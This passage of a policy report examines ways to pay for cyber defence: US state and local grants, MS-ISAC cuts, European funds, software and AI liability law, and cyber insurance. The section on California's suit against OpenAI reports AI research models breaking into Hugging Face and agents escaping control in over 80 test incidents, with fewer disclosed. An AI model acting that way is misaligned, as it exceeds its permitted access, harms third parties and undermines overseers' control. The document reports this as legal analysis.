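| **Training** | 69 | $15 million |
| **Contractors** | 34 | $8 million |
| **Login security** | 43 | $4 million |
| **Written policies** | 15 | $3.5 million |
| **Incident response** | 8 | $1 million |
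| **Recovery** | 3 | $250,000 |

Most of this spending is on sensible, ordinary security. Surprisingly little went to recovery, although some of the combined projects probably included it. Backups are among the better uses of public money because they also make other organisations less attractive to ransom gangs.

GAO concluded that FEMA and CISA had followed the law in reviewing applications. It also interviewed officials from seven states and two territories, a sample it warns is too small to represent the country. Eight of the nine had struggled with the application, sometimes because the one person who knew the system had left. Six had trouble with the matching requirement, and one said it kept small communities out of the program, though larger ones could absorb it. DHS could waive the match for hardship, but a town had to know about the waiver, apply for it and wait.

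The money also moved slowly. GAO examined seven applicants in detail, and all seven reported no progress for 2023, either because DHS was holding their funds until they submitted projects or because they had not yet spent any. A grant like this can prepare a town for attacks in general, but it won't arrive in time to stop a particular attack, because attackers now exploit new flaws within days. Darby wants a separate emergency fund that can approve spending within days.

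The formula for dividing the money depended little on risk. Every state received at least 1% of the total, so Wyoming was due about $10 million over four years, or about $17 per resident. Tennessee received about $21 million, or about $3 per resident. The law required CISA to study a formula based on risk by September 2024, but GAO reported in April 2025 that CISA had not delivered the study.

### How the programme lapsed

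To keep a federal grant programme going, Congress has to authorise it, which makes spending legal, and appropriate money for it. From late 2025 Congress did some authorising but apparently appropriated no money.

The authority for federal state and local cyber grants expired at the end of September 2025. The deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown in November temporarily revived it, according to StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants, But Funding Remains Unclear* (2025). CyberScoop reported that the extension ran to January 30, 2026. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that negotiators had agreed on a package that would extend the programme until the end of September. In May, MeriTalk reported that Congress had reauthorised the grants but that they had no funding.

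In the meantime, a longer renewal has stalled. In November 2025, the House passed the PILLAR Act (*Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience Act*), which would continue the programme through 2033. Dowdall, who lobbies for the National Association of Counties, notes that the House passed it by unanimous consent, and that it would widen what the grants can buy and improve oversight of the money passed to local governments. Senators introduced a simpler bill on December 1, but it has not left committee. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, reports that a coalition of state and local associations then asked the Senate for $300 million for a single year.

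The next stopgap runs until December 11, 2026, according to the National Association of Counties' *Congress passes short-term funding bill, keeping the federal government funded* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the bill, lists an extension for the law that protects companies when they share information about attacks, but none for the grants. An early August draft of the bill's text, the committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), doesn't extend the grants either. The programme's authority therefore seems to have lapsed again at the end of September.

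In early December 2026, the programme had no new money and probably no legal authority to award any. States can still spend earlier grants, because each award lasts four years. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November. If the Senate doesn't pass the PILLAR Act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

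Supporters of taxpayer funding may find the next Congress more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Starks expects them to investigate budget cuts at CISA aggressively (*What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, 2026). But investigations alone won't restore funding, and the president can veto a spending bill.

### Fourteen thousand dollars each

Even at full strength, the programme was small for the number of organisations it was meant to help. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, served 18,000 state, local, tribal and territorial organisations, including public hospitals, utilities and schools. Dividing $250 million a year equally among them gives each about $14,000, about a tenth of what a security engineer might cost. More than 18,000 organisations could use help, since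 Ahern says that New York alone has more than 20,000 eligible for the grants.

Buying for everyone at once gets much more protection for $14,000. Tennessee concentrated on a few protections that it could provide to many local governments, including software that monitors computers for signs of an intruder. It also paid for managed services for places with no IT staff. The state's $21 million covered 89,684 machines, so the cost was at most about $234 each over the four rounds of grants, excluding any matching money. At that price, $14,000 a year for four years would protect about 240 machines, which is probably more than many small towns own.

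MS-ISAC was another way to share costs. It monitored networks, warned members about attacks and helped them respond, for free, because the federal government paid much of the cost. CISA cut this support by about $10 million in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the centre that September. Quinlan calls this a "partial defunding", but a County News report that accompanies Dowdall's article says the centre has lost all its federal funding. It now relies on members' fees. Organisations that can't afford the fee are the most likely to leave, and each time one does, the remaining members stop learning what is happening on its network.

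GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would restore the support with $50 million a year, or about $2,800 for each of the 18,000 organisations. The Center for Internet Security announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that states and towns can now use the cybersecurity grants to pay for membership. Ahern had complained in May that the rules forbade this. The change helps anyone with grant money left over, but no more grant money is coming for now.

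CISA has become less able to help. Ahern told Congress that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce in a year. New York officials now get less help, less threat intelligence and fewer classified briefings from it. Federal News Network reported that the January spending package included money to fill "critical" positions at CISA. The cuts matter for any larger programme because CISA would have to judge the applications. Under IFP's plan, it would also run or oversee the accreditation of toolmakers that want free or cheap AI.

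State and local governments can draw on other federal money, but not much of it is reserved for security. GAO's *Federal Grants* found 27 programmes that they could use for cybersecurity, none designed for it. The four agencies that kept track counted about $827 million spent this way in fiscal years 2019 to 2022, or a little over $200 million a year. Officials in seven of the nine states and territories that GAO interviewed about the cybersecurity grants planned to fall back on other FEMA programmes, but five said these would not be enough.

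Demand for subsidised cybersecurity is high among schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission set aside $200 million over three years for a pilot programme to fund their security equipment and services. It received 2,734 applications for a total of $3.7 billion, more than eighteen times the budget, and chose 707 participants in January 2025. The requests probably overstate what schools would buy with their own money, since applying for a subsidy takes little effort. The programme is funded by the Universal Service Fund levy on telephone companies, so it doesn't strictly use taxpayers' money.

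### What European governments pay for

Germany spends public money on the software that everybody shares. The federal government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, in 2022. By late 2024 the fund had put more than €23 million into about 60 open-source projects, an average of nearly €400,000 each. It pays the people who maintain the code to do specific work. The team behind Log4j, for example, received about €600,000.

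Paying maintainers directly suits free software, but the sums are small. Brundage's plan would have spent more than ten times as much on open-source code in 2026 alone.

Britain relies more on government-run services. Its Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 committed more than £210 million to protecting public services, largely through a central unit that sets priorities for departments and helps them deal with attacks. The NCSC also runs a free filter that stops public bodies' computers from reaching known malicious websites. Adding another council to such a filter costs very little and doesn't require the council to write a 16-part plan. However, a central service can't replace a council's old equipment.

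The European Union spends part of its cybersecurity money on emergencies. Its Cyber Solidarity Act set up a reserve of private security companies to help when a member state suffers a major attack. The EU's cybersecurity agency has €36 million over three years to run it. Because the reserve is shared, countries that would rarely need such a team don't each have to keep one. But the reserve arrives after attackers have got in, so it limits the damage from weak security without fixing the weaknesses.

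### Did anyone become safer?

Governments can easily count the computers they have protected, but they have much more trouble showing that attackers broke into fewer of them or did less damage. GAO's audit covers projects, rules and officials' opinions, but contains no measure of breaches.

Tennessee reports a 19.2% improvement in "cybersecurity maturity" among organisations that took part for three years. The figure comes from the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, in which organisations rate themselves from 1 to 7. For the 208 that completed it every year, the average score for detecting attacks rose from 2.98 in 2023 to 4.05 in 2025. An organisation scores 4 when it has partly documented its standards or procedures, and 5 only when it is putting them into practice or has formally accepted the risk of not doing so.

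Darby says the improvement "is not theoretical", and it probably reflects some real work. But the scores have obvious weaknesses. Organisations had to complete the review to qualify for grants, those that kept doing it for three years were presumably the most motivated, and people may rate themselves higher after some training. A town could also raise its score by writing better policies while leaving its pump controllers on the open internet.

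New York's evidence is more impressive because it concerns attacks. In 2023 the state began providing security tools to local governments, and it has now installed monitoring software on 102,806 of their machines. Ransomware incidents reported to the state fell from 14 in 2023 to none in the first four months of 2026. At the 2023 rate, the state would have received four or five reports in those months on average, and the chance of getting none would be about 1%, assuming the incidents are independent. New York had also made reporting compulsory since 2023, which should have raised the count.

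So bad luck in 2023 is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but something other than the state's tools might. Gangs may have changed their methods or moved on to richer targets, and there is no comparison group of similar New York counties without the tools. Ahern's other figures show incidents rising. The state's response team for local governments handled 145 incidents of all kinds in 2025 and 157 in about the first four months of 2026. Ahern attributes the rise partly to better reporting, which is plausible.

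He also compares two break-ins. Detecting and removing an intruder took 37 minutes in a county with the state's monitoring service, and two days after a comparable intrusion in a county without it. Faster responses should reduce damage, but two cases can't establish how large the effect usually is.

If New York's tools did cause the fall, that supports public funding in general more than the federal grants in particular, because the state built much of the system itself. Federal grants are paying for a later addition of more than 112,000 physical login keys for over 160 local bodies.

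The government could run a better test at little cost. When a programme has many more good applicants than money, officials can choose among them by lottery and then compare breaches at the winners and losers. The schools pilot turned away about 2,000 applicants, though not at random. Congress would still learn more from following the accepted and rejected applicants for a few years than from another count of installed software. The breach-tracking system that CSIS proposes would supply the data.

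### Budgets that end

Public money can disappear almost as suddenly as a company's credits. The 2021 law set out four years of grants in advance, which let states plan for that period, but no grants followed. MS-ISAC had less warning. Much of modern security is sold by subscription, and Darby warns that Tennessee's local governments will lose their monitoring software if nobody renews theirs. A town that loses its monitoring must return to its old defences while attackers keep improving.

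Congress could reduce this risk by paying further ahead, as it does for veterans' medical care, which it funds a year in advance. States could take over the subscriptions and leave one-off purchases to federal grants. Taking pump controllers off the open internet, replacing equipment that no longer gets updates and fixing a backlog of old flaws all keep most of their value after a grant ends. If Congress can't promise steady funding, it should at least spend what it does provide on this kind of work.

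### Towns that would have paid anyway

A federal grant can also replace local spending. If a city had budgeted $200,000 for security and receives a $200,000 grant, it can buy the same equipment and use its own money to repave roads. The grant law forbids using the money to replace state or local funds, but an auditor can't observe what the city would have spent without the grant.

The evidence from other American grants is mixed. Economists often find that local governments spend more of a grant on its intended purpose than they would spend from an equal rise in residents' incomes. But Brian Knight's 2002 study of federal highway money found that states cut their own highway spending by nearly as much as they received. Nora Gordon found in 2004 that extra federal money for poor school districts raised spending at first, but that local cuts largely cancelled the increase within three years.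 Governments that receive a four-year cybersecurity grant could easily cut their own cybersecurity spending in the same way.

Grants should displace the least local spending in places that spend little on security to begin with. Some of the Tennessee organisations that joined the programme had no monitoring and no formal plan for responding to an attack, so they had no spending on either to cut. One state official told GAO that small towns may be "deciding between spending on paving roads or cybersecurity practices". This suggests giving full grants to such places and much smaller ones to cities that already have a security team. The matching rule came close to doing the reverse, because those cities found it easiest to meet.

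### Rewarding neglect

Grants may also reward owners who neglected their security. A programme for replacing old equipment gives much more to a town that skipped updates than to one that paid for them every year. If towns expect more grants, some will put off repairs. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss.

Refusing to help would mostly punish residents, who drink the water no matter who let the equipment decay. It is better to attach conditions to the money. From 2023, CISA required grant projects to address a list of basic practices, including extra login checks, working backups and an end to default passwords. But recipients had until the end of the four-year grant period to begin. Four years is reasonable for replacing an old control system but far too long for changing a password. Future grants could withhold part of the money until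 a town has taken the steps that cost almost nothing.

Conditions on public money won't solve the problem for a large private company that chose to neglect its security, as Equifax did. The company can afford to pay, and it is fairer for its customers and shareholders to bear the cost than for taxpayers to. Public money for private owners is easiest to defend when a failure would hurt many outsiders and the owner can't pay, as with a small rural hospital.

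### Countries that wait for each other

Repairs to open-source software benefit every country that uses it, whichever one pays. Germany accounts for less than 5% of the world economy, so most of the benefit from its Sovereign Tech Agency's work presumably goes to foreigners. In Varian's total-effort model, the country with the most to gain would pay for everything. The United States would be a natural candidate, since it has the largest software industry and many exposed organisations. Germany's contribution shows that governments don't always leave the whole bill to the country with the most to gain, but the contribution is small, which suggests that they sometimes do.

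Countries can share the cost by agreement. A 2025 study commissioned by GitHub, a Microsoft company where many developers keep their code, proposed a European version of the German fund with at least €350 million over seven years. With 27 governments contributing, more of the benefit would go to the countries that pay. Easterly's idea of a fund paid for partly by American allies follows the same reasoning. The United States shouldn't wait for such agreements, which are slow, because it would gain from many repairs even if it paid for them alone.

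Free-riding is much less of a problem for waterworks and hospitals, because most of the benefit stays in the country that pays. An American programme to secure Minnesota's water systems helps Minnesotans whether or not Canada has one. It may push some attackers towards Canada, which would then have more reason to pay for its own programme.

A harder objection to answer is that suppliers have less reason to stop selling faulty products if public money keeps paying for towns to work around the flaws.

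## The case for making software and AI companies liable

Suppliers would have more reason to stop selling faulty products if they had to pay for the harm those products cause. Supporters of this kind of liability would apply it to companies whose software and equipment attackers break into, and to AI developers whose models help attackers do it.

After an attack, a successful liability claim makes the company at fault compensate the victim. The prospect of such claims can also change what companies spend on security beforehand. Suppose a flaw in a billing program has a 5% chance of costing customers $40 million this year, and $1 million of testing would cut the chance to 1%. The testing would save customers $1.6 million on average, but the software's maker has little reason to pay for it unless it expects to bear those losses.

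Liability wouldn't give a waterworks money to defend itself. The waterworks would get safer products, and perhaps compensation several years after an attack, but it would probably also pay more for its software, because makers would try to pass on the cost of testing and damages. A town that can't afford a security engineer now still couldn't hire one, though it might have fewer flaws to deal with.

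### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, it pays for harm caused by a defect no matter how careful it was. A safe harbour protects a company from claims if it followed a recognised set of practices.

Suppose a vendor's product has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost customers $100 million. Thorough testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 4%. Following an official checklist written some years ago costs $1 million and cuts the chance only to 8%. If courts regard thorough testing as reasonable care, the rules have the following effects.

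| Rule | What the vendor does | Vendor's expected cost | Loss left with customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No liability** | Nothing | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Negligence** | Tests thoroughly | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| **Strict liability** | Tests thoroughly | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |
| **Safe harbour with the old checklist** | Follows the checklist | $1 million | $8 million | $9 million |

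Negligence and strict liability lead to the same amount of testing here, but strict liability also makes the vendor pay for failures that testing misses. The vendor therefore has a reason to look for improvements no court has thought of. Judges also don't have to decide how much testing is reasonable, although they still have to decide what counts as a defect, and nearly every large program contains flaws. Negligence gives customers more reason to protect themselves, which matters most in Varian's weakest-link case.

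A safe harbour shields vendors from liability if they follow a set list of security practices. It is predictable and easy to apply, but it gives a vendor no legal reason to do more than the list requires, and the list goes out of date quickly when AI keeps changing how attackers work. Ohio has had a safe harbour since 2018 for organisations that suffer a data breach despite following a recognised security standard. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed that Congress stop powerful software makers from disclaiming liability in their contracts, while protecting those that followed good development practices, but Congress never enacted the proposal. A better version would update the list every year and withhold protection from a vendor that had ignored a flaw it knew about.

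### When the company can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $50 million has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected harm is $20 million, but the firm would be bankrupt after paying $50 million, so it expects to pay only 1% of that, or $500,000.

Spending $3 million on testing that would remove the danger completely would be an excellent investment for society, but the firm would refuse because it would save itself only $0.5 million. Raising the damages wouldn't help, since the firm already stands to lose everything. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

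The problem is worst where thousands of organisations use a small company's product, which is common in software. It can also affect companies that hold sensitive data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy about two years after a 2023 breach, as Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data* recounts. California sued over the breach only after the bankruptcy filing. 23andMe had other financial troubles, but people with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors.

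Governments can require risky firms to carry liability insurance, or they can set security rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

### Why software makers seldom pay

Most software contracts disclaim any promise that the product is free of flaws and cap the damages, often at a year's fees. A clinic that pays $5,000 a year for a program and loses $400,000 because of a flaw in it might recover only $5,000. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a clinic has to accept the standard ones or buy elsewhere.

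People outside the contract haven't agreed to any cap, but American courts often reject their claims too, under the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in a utility's software and cut off the water for three days. A café that loses $3,000 of sales probably can't recover it from the software maker. If the attack also floods a family's house, the rule doesn't stop the family from suing, because they have suffered property damage.

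The rule reflects judges' reasonable worry that one mistake can cause small financial losses to millions of people, and that no company could predict or insure the total. But most harm from cyberattacks is financial, so the rule removes much of the pressure that liability would otherwise put on software makers.

Investors often have better claims than customers. SolarWinds, whose software spread the 2020 attack, agreed in 2022 to pay shareholders $26 million.

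### Delta against CrowdStrike

The leading American case raises the same obstacles, although it concerns a faulty update rather than an attack. On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its costs at $550 million, offset by $50 million in fuel savings (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

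Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by trying the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let the airline pursue a claim of gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. She also allowed a reduced version of its fraud claim and a claim of computer trespass, based on Delta's allegation that it had opted out of automatic updates. Georgia judges dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail, so Delta still has to prove its claims.

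CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars". The contract also excludes indirect losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Judge Ellerbe was mostly unpersuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She wrote that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule if they had wanted to, as quoted in Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. That reasoning is fair to an airline with its own lawyers, but much less fair to a clinic that accepted standard terms without negotiating.

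Airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance did worse. A federal judge ruled that a law limiting state regulation of airlines barred their claims. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports that he expected such liability to change what security vendors offered airlines. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

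According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026, the two sides in the Delta case were still exchanging evidence. The company had offered some customers settlements, which it called immaterial and which its insurers will cover in full. It also recorded $18 million of expenses, after insurance, for the outage and related matters that quarter, which is about twice the most it expects to owe Delta. A lawsuit can therefore cost a company a lot even if the victim gets little, and much of the money presumably goes to lawyers.

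Litigation over MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, bears more directly on cyberattacks. In 2023 a criminal gang used a flaw in MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, and people whose data it took began suing Progress that year. Many had never heard of Progress, so they had no contract with it to negotiate.

### Two European laws

The European Union has gone further than the United States, with one law that sets security rules for products and another that entitles people to compensation for defective ones.

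The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to other devices or to a network. It came into force on December 10, 2024, but most of its duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess a product's security risks before selling it, test it regularly, and fix its flaws for at least five years unless people are likely to use it for less time. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, a manufacturer can't excuse a weak product by pointing to the cost of improving it. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

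One duty, already in force since September 11, 2026, requires a manufacturer to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product.

Rules like these partly avoid the judgment-proof problem, because a regulator can keep a dangerous product off the market even if its maker could never pay for the damage. But they will do little for equipment already in use, such as pump controllers, which can stay in service for twenty years. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that products that go on the market before December 11, 2027 are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, though the reporting duty still applies.

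The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A product can be defective because its manufacturer failed to provide a needed security update. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, and they remain liable even if a hacker also contributed to the harm. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

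However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of personal data. If an attacker exploits a flaw to disable a hospital's equipment and a patient is injured as a result, the patient may have a claim, but the hospital can't use the directive to recover the ransom it paid or the income it lost.

### When someone else misuses the model

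An AI developer's position is different because its product may work as intended. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, then to win damages from the developer, the hospital has to show that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the loss, even though a criminal carried out the attack. It also has to find out which model the criminal used. If another model would have worked as well, the developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

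Surnow compares AI developers with American gunmakers, which are generally immune from claims over shootings but can lose that protection if they knowingly break the rules on selling guns. She concludes that holding AI companies responsible for misuse makes more sense if the law first defines who may have the models. She notes that Anthropic has so far faced no repercussions for a 2025 espionage campaign that used its Claude model.

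The comparison with guns has limits. Congress gave gunmakers their immunity in a 2005 law, and AI developers have nothing equivalent. A gunmaker also loses control of a gun after selling it, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. If a developer did nothing after three credible warnings that a customer was breaking into hospitals, the next hospital attacked would have a strong argument that the developer was negligent. The argument would be much weaker if the customer had passed identity checks and disguised the attack as routine maintenance.

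The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or stop anyone who has downloaded it, just as a gun maker can't control a gun it has sold. Making developers liable for everything people do with these models might stop them from releasing the models in countries with strict courts. Criminals could still download models from elsewhere, so victims might gain very little.

A negligence rule for models that developers run themselves seems the best starting point. It would cover things a developer can control, such as checking customers, watching for attacks and acting on warnings. Strict liability would require courts to decide how much of every AI-assisted attack to blame on the model, and they would have poor evidence for deciding this.

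### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its research models broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

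The case involves no criminal customer between OpenAI and the victim, so it avoids the hardest part of a misuse claim. For the same reason, even if California won, hospitals would learn little about whether they could sue an AI company when someone else uses its model to attack them.

Bonta relies on two laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. He also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares, because it could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. California describes the break-in as "entirely foreseeable", according to *California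 sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson says in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the company has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He adds that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. The fact that other labs share the problem may show that it is hard to solve, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI misled people about it.

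California is seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. It also wants $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson by counting about 240,000 misleading communications about medical implants, at $1,250 each.

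The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict, because the damage was small and fell mostly on one company. American courts also disagree about how far nuisance law should reach. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids, while California's courts have been more willing to apply the law to products. An earlier ruling on AI might come from Florida, whose June 2026 suit over ChatGPT pleads negligence and strict liability as well as nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). That suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not hacking.

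### Do legal duties improve security?

The best-known evidence concerns a milder duty than liability. In 2003, American states began to require organisations to tell people when their personal data was stolen. These laws exposed careless organisations to lawsuits and bad publicity, though they didn't require anyone to improve security.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted disclosure laws at different times, the study could compare changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that had not. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

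In a state with 10,000 such thefts a year, a 6.1% reduction would mean 610 fewer. That is a good result for a cheap law, but most of the thefts would still happen. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Some of the reduction may also have come from people who froze their credit after receiving a notice, which prevents fraud without making any company more secure.

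Lawsuits may also reward the wrong behaviour. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) found that the odds of a lawsuit were six times lower when the breached company gave people free credit monitoring. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk considerably without improving its security.

Nobody seems to have measured the effects of full liability for insecure software, because hardly any country has tried it. Europe's new directive might eventually provide evidence, at least for injuries to individuals.

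### Paying for a defence fund

Fines and damages don't normally pay for anyone else's defence against cyberattacks. California law allows money from Unfair Competition Law penalties to be spent only on enforcing consumer protection law, so a large penalty against OpenAI wouldn't buy equipment for a water utility.

Nuisance law can do more, because a court may order the defendant to pay for removing a danger. In 2000, Santa Clara County sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and other Californian cities and counties joined the lawsuit. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million, largely to make homes with lead paint safe. Families could get help before a child was poisoned, and without suing anyone. But the lawsuit took 19 years, and most software would be obsolete by then.

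Settlements can be faster. The California Department of Justice describes one from December 2025 with Hyundai and Kia, which had sold cars that were unusually easy to steal. The companies will install a free security update and compensate eligible owners for damage by thieves. A similar settlement with the maker of an insecure pump controller could require it to secure or replace every exposed unit, including those at utilities that haven't been attacked yet. This is probably the most useful form of liability for under-resourced defenders, because it makes the company that sold the faulty product pay for prevention.

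A general defence fund would be harder to protect from being spent on other things. In 1998 American tobacco companies agreed to pay states about $206 billion over 25 years, but states have spent only a small percentage of their tobacco income on preventing smoking. A settlement should therefore specify the work it will fund. Settlement money also arrives at unpredictable times, so it suits one-off repairs, as a short-lived grant does.

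### Small vendors and volunteers

Legal duties cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $100,000 security review is 10% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $1 million, and 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. Some small vendors would close or sell themselves to larger ones, leaving customers with less choice.

Exempting small vendors completely would be a mistake, since a tiny company can make a controller that hundreds of utilities use. Damages also influence small companies the least, because of the judgment-proof problem. It makes more sense to base the rules on how much harm a product could do and to help small vendors with the cost of compliance. The Cyber Resilience Act gives small manufacturers a little relief by sparing them from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

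Volunteers need an exemption. People who give code away earn nothing from it to cover the cost of a lawsuit, and would probably stop if one were likely. Both European laws include exceptions meant to prevent this. The directive excludes free software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act generally treats free software as being on the market only if someone charges for it or makes money from it in certain other ways. Orrick's guide explains that people who contribute code to a project without controlling its releases aren't responsible for it, and that a link asking for donations doesn't make a project commercial. Foundations and companies that support free software can qualify as "stewards", which have lighter duties and don't face fines for breaching them.

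The responsibility passes to companies that build free software into products they sell. They must check the components they use, report any flaws they find to the maintainers, and share any fixes they have written. Under the directive, they are also liable if a free component makes their product defective and somebody gets hurt.

Liability gives companies that profit from free software a reason to pay for its upkeep. A manufacturer facing $10 million of expected claims over a free component might well spend $200,000 to have it reviewed. Some manufacturers would still free-ride, but more would have enough at stake to pay for the upkeep alone. Others might write their own replacements, which could be worse than the free version.

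### Customers who don't install the fix

Supplier liability can also make customers less careful. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studied a 1994 American law that ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft more than 18 years old. It found that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% after the manufacturer's liability for an aircraft ended. Owners had retired old planes, flown less at night and taken more precautions.

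The result may not carry over fully to software, because a pilot risks his life and can see many of the dangers, while a town clerk can't inspect a program for flaws. But customers control some things that suppliers don't. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta recovered slowly partly because it had old computer systems and refused offers of help, and other airlines did recover faster. Equifax also had control over the system it forgot about.

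Courts can reduce damages when the victim was careless. If a hospital loses $1 million because of a software flaw and a judge finds the hospital 40% responsible for ignoring a fix, the supplier would pay $600,000. The supplier should pay more if the fix was hard to install, as fixes for medical equipment often are, and less if the hospital only had to press a button. When attackers use only known weaknesses, as in the recent attacks the NCSC described, many victims would presumably bear some of the loss.

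## The case for organisations paying for themselves, with insurance

If a hospital ought to bear part of a loss because it ignored a fix, perhaps it should pay for its own protection from the start. Its staff control the machines and know which ones patients depend on. A grant officer in Washington can't know that a pump controller is still connected to an old cellular modem, but the operator who installed the modem might remember it. Owners also have more reason to look for such weaknesses if they expect to pay for a break-in than if they can wait for a subsidy.

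Some small organisations can also raise the money more easily than they admit. A water utility with 2,000 customers could pay for a $40,000 project by charging each customer an extra $20 over one year, so the people who drink the water would pay to protect it. With 200 customers, the charge would be $200 each, which is much harder to justify, and many American water systems are about that small.

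Insurance is meant to cover the losses that remain. Supporters also expect it to improve security, because an insurer that loses money on every break-in has reason to charge careless clients more, insist on basic safeguards and send experts quickly when something goes wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a think tank, argued that the insurance industry could do far more to improve security than it had. FDD (2019), another think tank, thought that if government contractors bought even a basic policy, with advice before an attack and help after it, security would improve at a small fraction of what attacks cost.

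### How a cyber policy works

The client pays a yearly premium, and the insurer promises to pay certain costs of an attack up to a limit. First-party cover pays for the client's own losses, such as the cost of investigators, data recovery, lost income and sometimes a ransom. Third-party cover pays claims by other people, such as patients whose records a thief has published. The client pays the deductible, which is the first part of any loss, and anything the policy excludes.

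Suppose a clinic's policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit. An attack costs the clinic $400,000, including $40,000 to replace obsolete computers with better ones. Insurers generally pay to restore a system but not to improve it, so the covered loss is $360,000. Subtracting the deductible leaves $335,000, which is over the limit, so the insurer pays $250,000 and the clinic pays the remaining $150,000.

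Before selling a policy, the insurer sends a questionnaire about security measures such as backups, login checks and updates. Many insurers also scan the applicant's internet-facing machines. The answers can later affect whether the insurer pays a claim. A 2024 ransomware attack cost the city of Hamilton, Ontario, more than C$18 million. Its insurer refused to pay because the city had not finished installing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

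When an attack happens, the client calls a hotline and the insurer sends lawyers, investigators and negotiators from an approved list. For a town with one IT worker, this may be the most valuable part of the policy, since such a team is hard to find during an attack. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, call response services the success story of cyber insurance. But they point out a conflict of interest. A frank public statement might reduce a fine the insurer would have to pay, but damage the client's reputation, which the insurer doesn't cover.

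### Risky clients and careless ones

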